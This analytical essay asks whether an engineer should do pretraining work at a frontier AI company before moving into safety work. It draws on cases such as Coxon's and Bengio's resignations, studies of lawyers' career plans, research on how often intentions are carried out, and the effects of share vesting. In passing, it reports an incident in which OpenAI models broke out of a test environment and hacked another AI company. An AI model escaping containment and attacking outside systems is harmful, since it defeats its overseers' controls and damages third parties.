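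| Jacob Coxon | Three years of pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | No sign of it | Faster progress and AI agents escaping control | Standing as an insider | Public campaigning; no safety job by mid-November 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Decades of academic deep learning research | No | ChatGPT | Scientific reputation | Founded a safety nonprofit |
| John Schulman | Reinforcement learning and later training stages at OpenAI | Unclear | A wish to concentrate on alignment | Research skill | Left Anthropic after about six months |
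| Lilian Weng | Robotics and applied research at OpenAI | No, the company asked her | The release of GPT-4 | Technical and management skill | Led safety work, then helped found an AI start-up |
| Anthropic's founders | For several, scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Unclear | Concern about safety at OpenAI | Skills, contacts and reputation | A large safety staff and another frontier company |

### Jacob Coxon

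Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, did almost exactly the job that the engineer is considering. According to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about AI escaping human control, while still at school, long before he worked on AI. After Cambridge he tried commodity trading and took what he called a gap year. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI and specialised in pretraining. A former colleague, Will DePue, remembers him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns about the technology.

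At that time Coxon assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to. He says the period "felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime". Nothing in the profile suggests that he chose pretraining in order to do safety work later, though the remark could describe a loose version of the work-first plan. A friend once argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and that he should move to something else, but he stayed. He also noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team resigned, but he didn't follow them.

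Around May 2026 he moved to Anthropic. In a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished, he said he chose the company because it was known for its safety efforts. His concern about safety led him to change employers, but he continued to work on pretraining.

The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds that he arranged a transfer from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, and that this didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom". If so, he briefly made the switch the engineer is considering. This needs confirmation, because his resignation post mentions only pretraining research and his interviews with TIME, Axios and the Wall Street Journal don't mention a transfer.

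He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had concluded AI progress was speeding up and was not under control. No single discovery made him leave. As evidence that progress was speeding up, he pointed to AI companies' recent announcements of solutions to several old mathematics problems. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, strongly influenced his conclusion that progress was not under control.

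Coxon's complaint was more about the race among AI companies than about his employer. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic by far the most responsible of the companies. His case is relevant to engineers who hope to solve the problem by choosing a careful employer, because he had already tried that.

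Forlini (2026) reported that the post had drawn more than 150 million views by 10 September and complained that it frightened people without telling them what to do. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Within days, the heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow down. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Others saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon told his profiler that he made the decision alone and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people did help spread his statements.

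It is hard to say how much of the reaction Coxon caused. Fortune (2026) counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023. More than 1,100 of their employees had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Hugging Face attack had also made the public more willing to listen. Coxon's post may have brought forward a conversation that was about to happen anyway.

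Since then he has mostly campaigned. On 5 October he told a New York City Council hearing that the companies were behaving extremely recklessly and that some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). But NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes him as saying at Stanford on 9 November that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. He also called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked having them. After some ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

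Ten days later he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters and told the news agency AFP that he planned to work for a nonprofit. AFP's English report, published in The Standard as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), says this might be in AI safety research. The French version, published by Boursorama as *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), says forecasting research. The French version is more likely to be right, because he had told TIME that he hoped to do work like the AI Futures Project's, and he told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but that "there's not enough time for that".

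Three years of pretraining work have not yet led Coxon to a safety role, and he thinks it is too late for a technical one. He has used almost none of his engineering skill since leaving. People listened to him because he had worked inside two frontier companies and could report what his colleagues believed, though he says he gave away no company secrets. Safety employers may care little about a famous company on a CV, but it helped him greatly in getting the public to listen. The profile describes Coxon as one of hundreds of similar researchers, and the next one to resign will be less of a novelty, so the engineer can't count on the same reception.

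The earlier model gives a rough idea of how this would have worked as a deliberate plan. Coxon thinks AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Someone who shared that view and began three years of pretraining work in September 2023 would have had 1.3 of the 4.3 years left for safety work. Under the original guess about harm, he would have to be nearly four times as productive as a beginner in safety to match someone who started in safety in 2023. If he couldn't have got a safety job then, which is likely for someone with no AI experience, he would only have to be 0.6 times as productive as that beginner to make up for the harm. A warning that helped bring about a real slowdown would easily meet both thresholds, though it might meet neither if the companies carry on as before.

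### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio is a professor in Montreal and one of the researchers who made deep learning work. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the basis of all current frontier models. On 8 October 2026 the news site Transformer published his open letter to frontier company staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). Many of those staff had trained under him or on his research. In the letter, he explains why he took so long to change direction.

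For years colleagues told him that the field was building something unsafe, and he minimised their arguments. He loved the work and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm, so he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution before it arrived. He now calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to carry on. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed and still had no reliable way to control its systems. He decided to spend the rest of his life reducing the risks.

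Bengio never planned to work on capabilities first and safety later, so his career can't show whether such plans succeed. But his account bears on the third premise of the engineer's case, that she will leave when the time comes. She would have to decide when that is, after years of doing work she enjoyed and was good at. Bengio had no financial stake comparable to shares in a frontier company, and his judgement still failed him. People can misremember their own motives, and a story about changing his mind helps him persuade others to change theirs. But he blames himself for something serious, which makes his account easier to believe.

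In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people and will respect their safety instructions. He writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. Few people could have raised that much. He drew on a scientific reputation built over several decades, and the engineer would not gain one like it from three years on a confidential pretraining project. He also doesn't recommend working on capabilities first, as he did. He wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the early warnings.

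In his letter, he asks people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, with no exception for those on safety teams. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that their safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that an American company must beat China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, and he says nonprofits such as LawZero lack time and people.

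Bengio is recruiting for his own side, and he doesn't estimate how much a safety researcher achieves inside a company compared with outside it. Coxon has left and still isn't sure. The letter gives some support to the second premise, that frontier skills carry over, because Bengio clearly thinks the people he is addressing would be useful at a nonprofit. It doesn't support joining a company first to become one of those people, because his argument for leaving would apply to a new employee from the first day.

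### People who already worked on safety

Several departures that people cite as successful switches began in a safety or policy job. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He was already working on safety, unlike Coxon, who went into pretraining. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that the public can't demand restraint while it can't see what happens inside these companies. He wants to show that independent checks are possible.

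Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung both worked on governance at OpenAI. Kokotajlo later started the AI Futures Project, and Leung became chief technology officer at UK AISI. Josh Engels did interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Their careers suggest that outside organisations value people who have worked inside the companies, which is a good argument for joining a company's safety team. But these weren't capabilities jobs, so they don't show that people who join a capabilities team later move to safety work.

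Most of the famous resignations are of this type too. Fortune compares Coxon's exit with those of Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike and Sharma were safety researchers, and Sharma left both Anthropic and the field to study poetry. Sutskever was co-leading a safety team when he resigned. Only Hinton, a deep learning pioneer, came directly from capabilities research as Coxon did. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, when he was 75 and close to retirement.

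Less famous people also switch from capabilities to safety work, but they leave little evidence of why. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems, then did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and later became chief scientist at UK AISI. The engineer could take some encouragement from Irving's career, but a list of jobs doesn't show whether Irving took the first one with the later ones in mind. His years of safety research before joining the institute probably helped him more than the theorem proving did.

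### Switches that reversed, and one that people dispute

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, developed several standard reinforcement learning methods and led the training that turned the company's raw models into ChatGPT. In August 2024 he announced on X that he was moving to Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that OpenAI had supported alignment research. He left Anthropic about six months later and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, a new company that builds AI models and tools for training them.

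If the engineer doubled her productivity in three years of pretraining work and then spent only six months in safety, she would produce as much as a beginner does in one year. The harm from her pretraining work would cancel three-quarters of that. A study that recorded her move into safety but not how long she stayed would still count her as a success.

Lilian Weng worked on robotics and applied research at OpenAI until the company asked her, after GPT-4, to bring its safety work together in one team. Her employer initiated the switch, a route the engineer might easily overlook. Weng left in November 2024 and helped to found Thinking Machines Lab. She has reportedly since returned to OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, which Coxon wants companies to agree not to accelerate. If so, her skills carried over well in both directions. Career capital that makes someone valuable to a safety team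 usually makes them valuable to a capabilities team too, and the capabilities team can often pay more.

Sutskever's path is harder to classify. He led the scaling of OpenAI's language models, began co-leading its superalignment team in 2023, and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. The company aims both to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to make it safe.

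The founding of Anthropic raises the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Its founders left OpenAI and presented their new company as more safety-minded, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Several of them had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The founders used nearly everything they had gained at OpenAI, including their skills, their contacts with one another and the reputation that attracts investors.

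If this counts as a switch to safety, it is the most consequential one on record. Anthropic employs many safety researchers. Coxon found its safety efforts earnest, and he says its staff debate the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded. But Anthropic also trains some of the most capable models in the world, and Coxon includes it among the companies he accuses of racing recklessly. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was valued at about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

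Much of the dispute is about what would have happened without Anthropic. If another company would have taken its place at the frontier and cared less about safety, the founders probably reduced the risk. If competition from Anthropic made OpenAI and Google move faster, they may have increased it, whatever they intended. Nobody can observe what would have happened had they stayed at OpenAI, so both views are consistent with the same history.

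Coxon's career offers one small piece of evidence against Anthropic. Its reputation for safety attracted him when he was worried and ready to leave OpenAI, and the company then put him to work on pretraining. Without a safety-minded competitor to join, he might have left the industry several months earlier, or he might have stayed at OpenAI. The engineer could avoid some of this ambiguity by listing, before she starts, the jobs she would count as safety work. Otherwise she may later move to a company with a better reputation, do the same job there, and feel that she has kept her promise.

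### Plans or changes of mind?

None of these people is known to have said they would work on capabilities first and safety later, and then done so. Coxon and Bengio changed their minds in a similar way. Both heard the argument against their work from people they knew and carried on. Seeing AI do things they hadn't expected so soon finally persuaded them.

Waiting for that kind of evidence is risky, because a system impressive enough to frighten an expert is also a sign that little time remains. Coxon left when he thought AI might be out of control within about 16 months. An engineer who plans to leave "when it gets dangerous" could easily wait as long and have little time left to use her training as she planned. Leaving on a date chosen in advance would avoid this problem, but these careers don't show how often people keep to such a date.

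The public record is also more likely to include people who changed their minds than people who carried out a work-first plan. Journalists prefer dramatic resignations to quiet transfers, and people who carried out such a plan have reason to keep quiet about it. Someone who says she gradually became alarmed will get more sympathy than someone who says she believed AI might kill everyone and spent three years speeding it up on purpose. Even Benton had intended to explain his move later, and wrote about it in September because Coxon's resignation was in the news. People who carried out a work-first plan may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

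But people who had such a plan and dropped it are even harder to identify. Before he left, Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found that they broadly shared his view of the risks. He says most of them had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could. More than 1,100 people signed the July letter while working at frontier companies, which gives some idea of how many might be in that position. Some signatories already had safety roles. Researchers could identify those who didn't from the public signatures and check on them in three years to learn how often people who are openly worried about AI leave capabilities work, including those who never give an interview.

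## Follow-through on similar plans in other careers

For decades, researchers have tracked the careers of lawyers, some of whom had plans much like the engineer's. Many American students enter law school hoping to practise public interest law, such as legal aid, public defence or nonprofit work. Many of them join large corporate firms instead, and some say they will stay only until they have paid off their student loans. A large firm offers training, a well-known name and high pay, much as a frontier AI company does. Public interest jobs pay less and can be harder to get.

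### Law students who wanted public interest work

Robert Granfield studied Harvard Law School in the 1980s and found that as many as 70 per cent of first-year students in 1986 wanted to practise public interest law, but few third-year students expected to start anywhere except a large private firm. Later writers often repeat a figure of 2 per cent from his book but disagree about what it means. *From Idealists to Hired Guns* (Bliss, 2018) gives it as the share of third-year students who planned to take a public interest job. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) gives it as the share of interested students who preferred legal aid, one kind of public interest work. Robert Stover found a smaller fall at the University of Denver in the late 1970s, from a third of students to a sixth. A more recent column in The Harvard Crimson says that about 10 per cent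 of Harvard's law graduates over three years took public interest jobs.

Most of these figures compare what students wanted at the start with what they expected near the end. Erlanger and colleagues instead compared what students wanted at the start with the jobs they actually took. They used a panel from the University of Wisconsin's law class of 1976, which answered questionnaires in 1973, before the first class, and in 1985. Of the 128 people with usable answers about their first job, 68 had mentioned reform or activist work in 1973. Fourteen of those 68 (21 per cent) started out in legal aid, public defence or a nonprofit, compared with three of the other 60 (5 per cent). Students with an early interest were about four times as likely to start in such a job, but four in five of them first took other work.

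Later career moves matter more for the engineer. Only two people in the sample were doing public interest work in 1985 after starting in another kind of job, one in solo practice and the other in a miscellaneous salaried job. None of the 27 people who had begun in firms of ten or more lawyers had made the move, and 20 of them were still in firms of that size. Both people who moved had shown the strongest interest in reform work in 1973. About 54 students had expressed some interest and then started elsewhere, so roughly 4 per cent of them were in public interest work nine years after graduating. With so few people, the true rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

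This is the closest the legal studies come to a follow-through rate. It falls short partly because Erlanger and colleagues didn't ask whether the students who joined firms planned to come back to public interest work. They also compared jobs at only two points in time, so they would have missed someone who spent four years in legal aid and left before 1985. Such departures were common, since 14 of the 17 people who started in public interest work had moved to something else by then. The number of public interest jobs was also limited. The engineer might do better, because safety organisations say they can't find experienced people.

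### "Only for a few years"

Bliss's study is closer to the work-first plan because he interviewed students while they were making the decision. He interviewed 66 students at one elite law school between 2008 and 2014, for a total of 153 interviews. Nineteen wanted public interest jobs in their first year and still did in their second. Another 18 started with the same preference but had accepted internships at large firms by their second year. No student moved in the opposite direction. Bliss chose a school with a strong public interest reputation and did not sample students randomly, so the near-even split is not an estimate for law students in general.

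The 18 students who changed direction sound a lot like the engineer. *Drifting Law Students* (The Practice, 2018), Bliss's shorter account of the study, reports that nearly all described the firm job as temporary and hoped to spend a few years paying down debt before returning to public interest work. Many disapproved of the firms they were joining, and some had expected the lawyers there to be "evil" or "soulless".

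But their plans were vague. Students told Bliss that they knew little about what public interest jobs existed. Large firms recruited at the start of the second year through a quick, centralised process, while public interest employers often hired in the third year or later. A student who turned down the firms risked ending up without a job. The engineer faces much the same choice between a definite offer today and a safety job that she only thinks she can get.

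Bliss also suggests that the promise to return let the students keep thinking of themselves as public interest lawyers while they prepared to work for corporations. A plan can do this even if it is a poor predictor of what people will later do. Several students also noticed that repeatedly telling interviewers they were enthusiastic about corporate work had started to make them believe it.

Bliss does not report how many of the 18 eventually went back. He does mention three students from his first group who had originally wanted public interest work and ended up in it because large firms postponed or withdrew their job offers during the recession.

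### Ten years after joining a large firm

*After the JD III* (Plickert, Dinovitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports on a much larger survey, which is more useful for seeing where lawyers end up. It covers a national sample of American lawyers who passed the bar in 2000 and were surveyed in 2002–03, 2007–08 and 2012–13. Both the first and last rounds were answered by 1,664 people. The table compares those who began in the largest firms with those who began in public interest work.

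| Where they worked in 2012–13 | Began in a firm of more than 250 lawyers (304 people) | Began in legal aid, public defence, public interest or nonprofit work (111 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice | 48% | 13% |
| Business, including company legal departments | 31% | 5% |
| Government | 11% | 18% |
| Legal aid, public defence, public interest or nonprofit work | 8% | 57% |
| Other | 1% | 6% |

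The last column combines three small groups, weighted by size. The published table's column headings are misprinted. Comparing the table with the percentages in the accompanying text shows that the headings are one place out from the federal government column onwards. Bliss followed the printed headings and reported that 7.2 per cent of large-firm lawyers had moved to public interest settings and 0.2 per cent to legal aid or public defence. With the headings corrected, 7.2 per cent had moved to nonprofits and education, 0.9 per cent to legal aid or public defence, and 0.2 per cent to public interest organisations. The total of about 8 per cent therefore consists mostly of university and nonprofit jobs, some of which may have little to do with helping people who can't afford a lawyer.

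It is harder to decide whether to count government jobs. Counting them raises the share of former large-firm lawyers in some kind of public service to about 20 per cent. A government AI institute would clearly count as a safety employer for the engineer, but much government legal work is ordinary public administration, which few idealistic students enter law school to do.

The table doesn't show how many of the large-firm lawyers had originally wanted public interest work, so it can't be used to calculate a follow-through rate. In Bliss's sample, 18 of the 39 students heading for large firms had originally wanted public interest jobs. If the national share were the same, and everyone who later moved came from that group, the follow-through rate would be 18 per cent, or 42 per cent with government included. If only a fifth of large-firm lawyers had started with that aim, still assuming that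 all the movers came from that group, the rate would be 42 per cent, or 98 per cent with government included. These are upper limits, and they vary too widely to be much use to the engineer.

In the survey, a quarter of lawyers who started in a large firm were working in a company's legal department ten years later. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Structuring Lawyers' Careers* describes this as a very common path and notes that these departments pay well. In the 2012–13 survey, median full-time pay in company legal departments was $180,000 for women and $210,000 for men, compared with $76,500 and $79,000 in legal aid and public defence. So most people who left the big firms kept a large part of their income, just as most researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind went to other large AI developers.

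Plickert and colleagues also found that the lawyers changed jobs less often as their careers went on. Between the first and second surveys, 62 per cent changed jobs at least once, compared with 36 per cent between the second and third, which were slightly further apart. If engineers behave similarly, those who haven't switched to safety work in the first several years become less likely to do so, though AI companies are changing much faster than law firms did.

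Some lawyers do move from private practice to public interest work and are glad they did. Harvard Law School's *The Great Firm Escape* (2022), a guide for lawyers leaving private practice, describes people who feel that their jobs finally match their values. Its examples show that the move is possible, but they don't show how many lawyers stay, because the guide is written for people who want to leave.

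### Does money explain it?

Law students who don't go into public interest law often blame their loans, and an experiment at New York University's law school provides some evidence for this. The school used a lottery to assign admitted students one of two financial aid packages, which *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) describes as having the same monetary value. Under one, students borrowed money for tuition and the school repaid the loan if they worked in public interest law. Under the other, the school paid the tuition and students had to pay it back if they did not work in public interest law.

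The two offers were financially equivalent, but students who received tuition up front took first jobs in public interest law at a rate 36 to 45 per cent higher than those with loans, according to the 2006 version of Field's *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*. That estimate comes from the classes in which the lottery did not affect who enrolled. The increase is relative, so if 20 per cent of the loan group had taken such jobs, 27 to 29 per cent of the tuition group would have done so. Field attributes the difference to people's dislike of being in debt, even when they expect someone else to pay it off.

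*Constrained After College* found a similar effect outside law. In the early 2000s a highly selective university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants, which made it possible to compare similar students with more and less debt. Debt led graduates to take jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to choose low-paid public interest work.

Not all the evidence links higher debt to less public interest work. Law360's *How Some Attys Are Ditching BigLaw For Public Interest Work* compares two classes at a law school that reduced its tuition support over time. The share of students taking a summer job in the public sector rose from 33 per cent in the first class, whose debts averaged about $37,000, to 52 per cent in the fourth, whose debts averaged $97,000. Erlanger and colleagues found no clear relationship between debt and first jobs in their small Wisconsin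 sample. However, classes can differ in many ways besides debt, so Field's lottery deserves more weight as evidence about cause and effect.

Field measured first jobs, not whether lawyers later left corporate law, and a well-paid AI engineer may have no debt at all. But the form of a financial arrangement might also matter for the engineer, even when the sums are the same. Suppose she expects to earn half as much at a government institute. She could get used to spending her full salary and cut back when she switches, or she could live on half her salary from the first month and save the rest for the years after the switch. Her earnings are the same either way, but she might find the second plan easier to carry out because she would never have to reduce her standard of living.

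A lawyer who moved from a large firm to legal aid could expect to lose more than half of her income, whereas some AI safety organisations offer base salaries close to those at frontier companies. But an engineer who leaves a frontier company might have to give up shares worth far more than any difference in salary, and no law graduate in these studies had to give up anything comparable.

### What people do with their intentions

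Psychologists have studied follow-through on intentions in general much more than follow-through on career plans. Paschal Sheeran's *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002) combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies. The average correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In a smaller set of studies on exercise, cancer screening and condom use, about half of the people who intended to act did so, and very few people acted without having intended to.

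A correlation may exaggerate how much intentions matter, because people who already exercise tend to intend to exercise. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) addressed this problem by reviewing 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened one group's intentions and then compared its behaviour with a control group's. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If half of a control group acted, an effect of that size would mean about 64 per cent of the other group did.

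Plans that specify a time and place seem to work better. An *implementation intention* ties an action to a situation, in the form "if this happens, then I will do that". Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found that they improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations. If half of a control group reached their goal, that effect would correspond to about 74 per cent of people with such plans reaching theirs.

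The engineer's "I'll move into safety after a few years" is an ordinary intention. An if-then plan would be something like "On 1 October 2028 I will send applications to these four organisations, whatever project I am working on." She would at least know when she had failed to follow that plan.

But nearly all of this research concerns actions that a person can usually do alone, often within days or weeks, such as taking a pill, going for a run or finishing an assignment. The engineer would have to remember her plan for years, during which her income, friends and opinions might change, and then persuade an employer to hire her. The finding that people carry out about half of their intentions is therefore not an estimate of how often they follow through on plans to change careers. If anything, the longer delay and the need for someone else's agreement suggest a lower rate, although people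 probably think harder about a career than about a run.

### People who stay in effective altruism

Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. Members have made several informal attempts to find out how long people stay. In 2018, Joey Savoie, who helps start charities in the movement, checked whether a few dozen people he had known in it about five years earlier were still involved. Roughly half had drifted away, and the most committed were the least likely to leave.

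Savoie's sample consisted of his own acquaintances, and he had to judge who still counted as involved. Peter Hurford tried to estimate retention from the movement's regular survey, which covers many more people, but someone who stops answering may have lost interest or may just have changed their email address. Benjamin Todd has also gathered figures on retention, but records kept by the movement's organisations best cover the people who stay in touch with them.

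Even perfect retention data would measure involvement in effective altruism, not whether people switch to safety work. An engineer could attend effective altruism meetings for 20 years and never leave pretraining, or lose interest in the movement and still take a job in AI security. But if a large share of people do lose touch within five years, an engineer should be wary of relying on the movement to keep reminding her of her plan.

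### Can she use any of these numbers?

These studies don't support even a rough range for AI researchers' chance of switching, so the engineer can't use them to estimate her own. The Wisconsin figure of 4 per cent comes from two people, the national survey of lawyers leaves out their original plans, and the figure of one half comes mostly from short-term health behaviour. Averaging the figures would produce a number with no clear meaning.

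If she could start in safety now and has eight years left, she needs an 88 per cent chance of switching to safety later. No group in these studies moved into public-spirited work after starting elsewhere at anywhere near that rate, so she would need good reasons to think that she is very different from them. If her only alternative is neutral work, she needs a much lower chance, and the legal studies are compatible with rates above and below it.

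She does have some reasons to expect to do better than the lawyers. She believes that AI could kill her and everyone she knows, which should motivate her more than a general wish to help the disadvantaged. She might also be able to switch without leaving her company, which few corporate lawyers can do. But strong convictions didn't keep the Wisconsin students to their plans, and Erlanger and colleagues describe them as probably one of the most idealistic and politically active generations ever to attend law school. The lawyers also had ten years to switch, and she may have far fewer.

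The engineer's past actions may be a better guide to whether she will switch than how strongly she feels. Among the Wisconsin students who had expressed an interest in reform work, 14 of the 40 who had taken part in a demonstration at college went on to a public interest job, compared with none of the 23 who hadn't. Past activism predicted first jobs better than the degree of interest students had expressed before law school. Of the students who joined a legal aid clinic or a similar programme during law school, 39 per cent took such a job, compared with 16 per cent of those who didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. The closest equivalent for the engineer would be unpaid safety work she has already done, such as an evaluation she built in her spare time or a paper she tried to reproduce. If she has worried about AI for two years and done no such work, she should probably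 lower her estimate of the chance that she will switch in three more years.

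## Why a planned departure is postponed or dropped

The engineer could keep believing in her plan and still fail to carry it out by leaving later than she meant to. Her employer would give her good reasons to postpone. In the earlier model with eight years left, leaving after four years instead of three lowers the plan's value from 9.25 to 7, below the 8 she would get by starting in safety straight away.

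### Shares that vest later

Frontier companies pay technical staff partly in shares or in options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price set when the company grants the options. Both *vest*, meaning the employee earns them gradually while she stays in the job. Technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years, so someone who leaves after three loses the last quarter of it.

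Suppose the engineer receives 40,000 shares that vest at 10,000 a year, and the price stays at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026. After three years she would have 10,000 unvested shares, worth $830,000. If she stayed one more year, she would own all 40,000 and have no unvested shares left to wait for.

But companies often make further grants to people they want to keep. If she received another 10,000 shares on every anniversary, each batch also vesting over four years, she would have 32,500 unvested shares after three years, worth $2.7 million. On every anniversary from the fourth onwards she would have 25,000, so leaving would always mean giving up unvested shares.

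80,000 Hours warns that pay at frontier companies often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees therefore don't leave as soon as they think they should. This effect is known as "golden handcuffs". The engineer can't prevent it, but when she signs the contract, she can decide that she will give up the last quarter of her first grant and whatever is still unvested from later ones. If she waits until 2029 to think about it, she will be weighing her plan against a specific sum of money.

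### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* gives an estimate of $232 billion for the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, an average of about $44 million each.

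Few people hold close to the average. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 600 employees have more than $100 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 5,100 more than $1 million. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* notes that the filing doesn't disclose individual holdings. Taxes, vesting and the cost of exercising options limit how much people can cash out.

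Most companies bar staff from selling shares for three to six months after a listing. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. According to Mint, they can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. After that, they must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and many will then have to wait 60 days before selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, written before the final pricing, lists 23 dates over about a year on which different groups of shareholders may sell more.

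An employee who wants to see what her shares sell for before she resigns will therefore always have another date to wait for. But these limits give her no financial reason to stay, because the early release dates also apply to former employees. If she resigns, she loses only her unvested shares and can still sell the rest.

If the engineer joined now, she would have missed most of this windfall. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that someone awarded options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million of stock, on average, once it vests. Shares granted at the listing price would grow as much only if the company came to be worth about $99 trillion. The $2.7 million in the example would therefore be a better guide to what she might give up by leaving than her colleagues' fortunes.

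### Pay outside the frontier companies

Salary alone would not always keep her there. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August, and The Free Press Journal later gave a range of $350,000 to $850,000. METR's advertised salaries overlap with both ranges, so if she moved to METR she would mainly lose her unvested shares.

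An engineer would give up more by moving to UK AISI. The top of its usual salary range is £145,000, or about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, so an engineer earning $400,000 would lose about $210,000 a year as well as her unvested shares. 80,000 Hours lists lower pay as a disadvantage for government institutes when they recruit.

Savings could cover this gap. In the example with yearly grants, 37,500 shares would have vested after three years, worth $3.1 million. If tax took 40 per cent, the remaining $1.9 million would replace the lost salary for almost nine years, longer than the five years of safety work left in the eight-year case. She would have to live on her salary in the meantime and sell shares as soon as the rules allowed, because otherwise her savings would still depend on the success of the company she planned to leave.

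### Is the listing helping people leave?

On the morning of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. The listing could lead some to leave because they can now sell some of the shares they have earned, but it could also lead some to stay because they can see exactly what the rest of their shares are worth.

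A hypothetical employee received options in November 2024 that would eventually cover $66 million of stock, vesting evenly over four years. By the listing she had earned half of them. With $33 million she could afford to take a safety job at any salary, or work unpaid, but she would get another $33 million by staying until November 2028. She already has enough to leave if she wants money mainly for security, but if she wants to give away as much as possible, the second half matters nearly as much as the first.

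Most of her colleagues have earned much less of their grants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half the staff have been at Anthropic for about nine months or less. After nine months on an even four-year schedule, an employee would have earned 19 per cent of her first grant. The listing probably makes it easier for several hundred early employees to leave, but gives thousands of recent ones a strong reason to stay.

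The little evidence available from before the listing suggests that shares discouraged people from leaving. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), Andrew Benson, the founder of Hill.com, told CNN that very few staff had left Anthropic. He said the company's rise had certainly kept people there because they knew what leaving would cost them.

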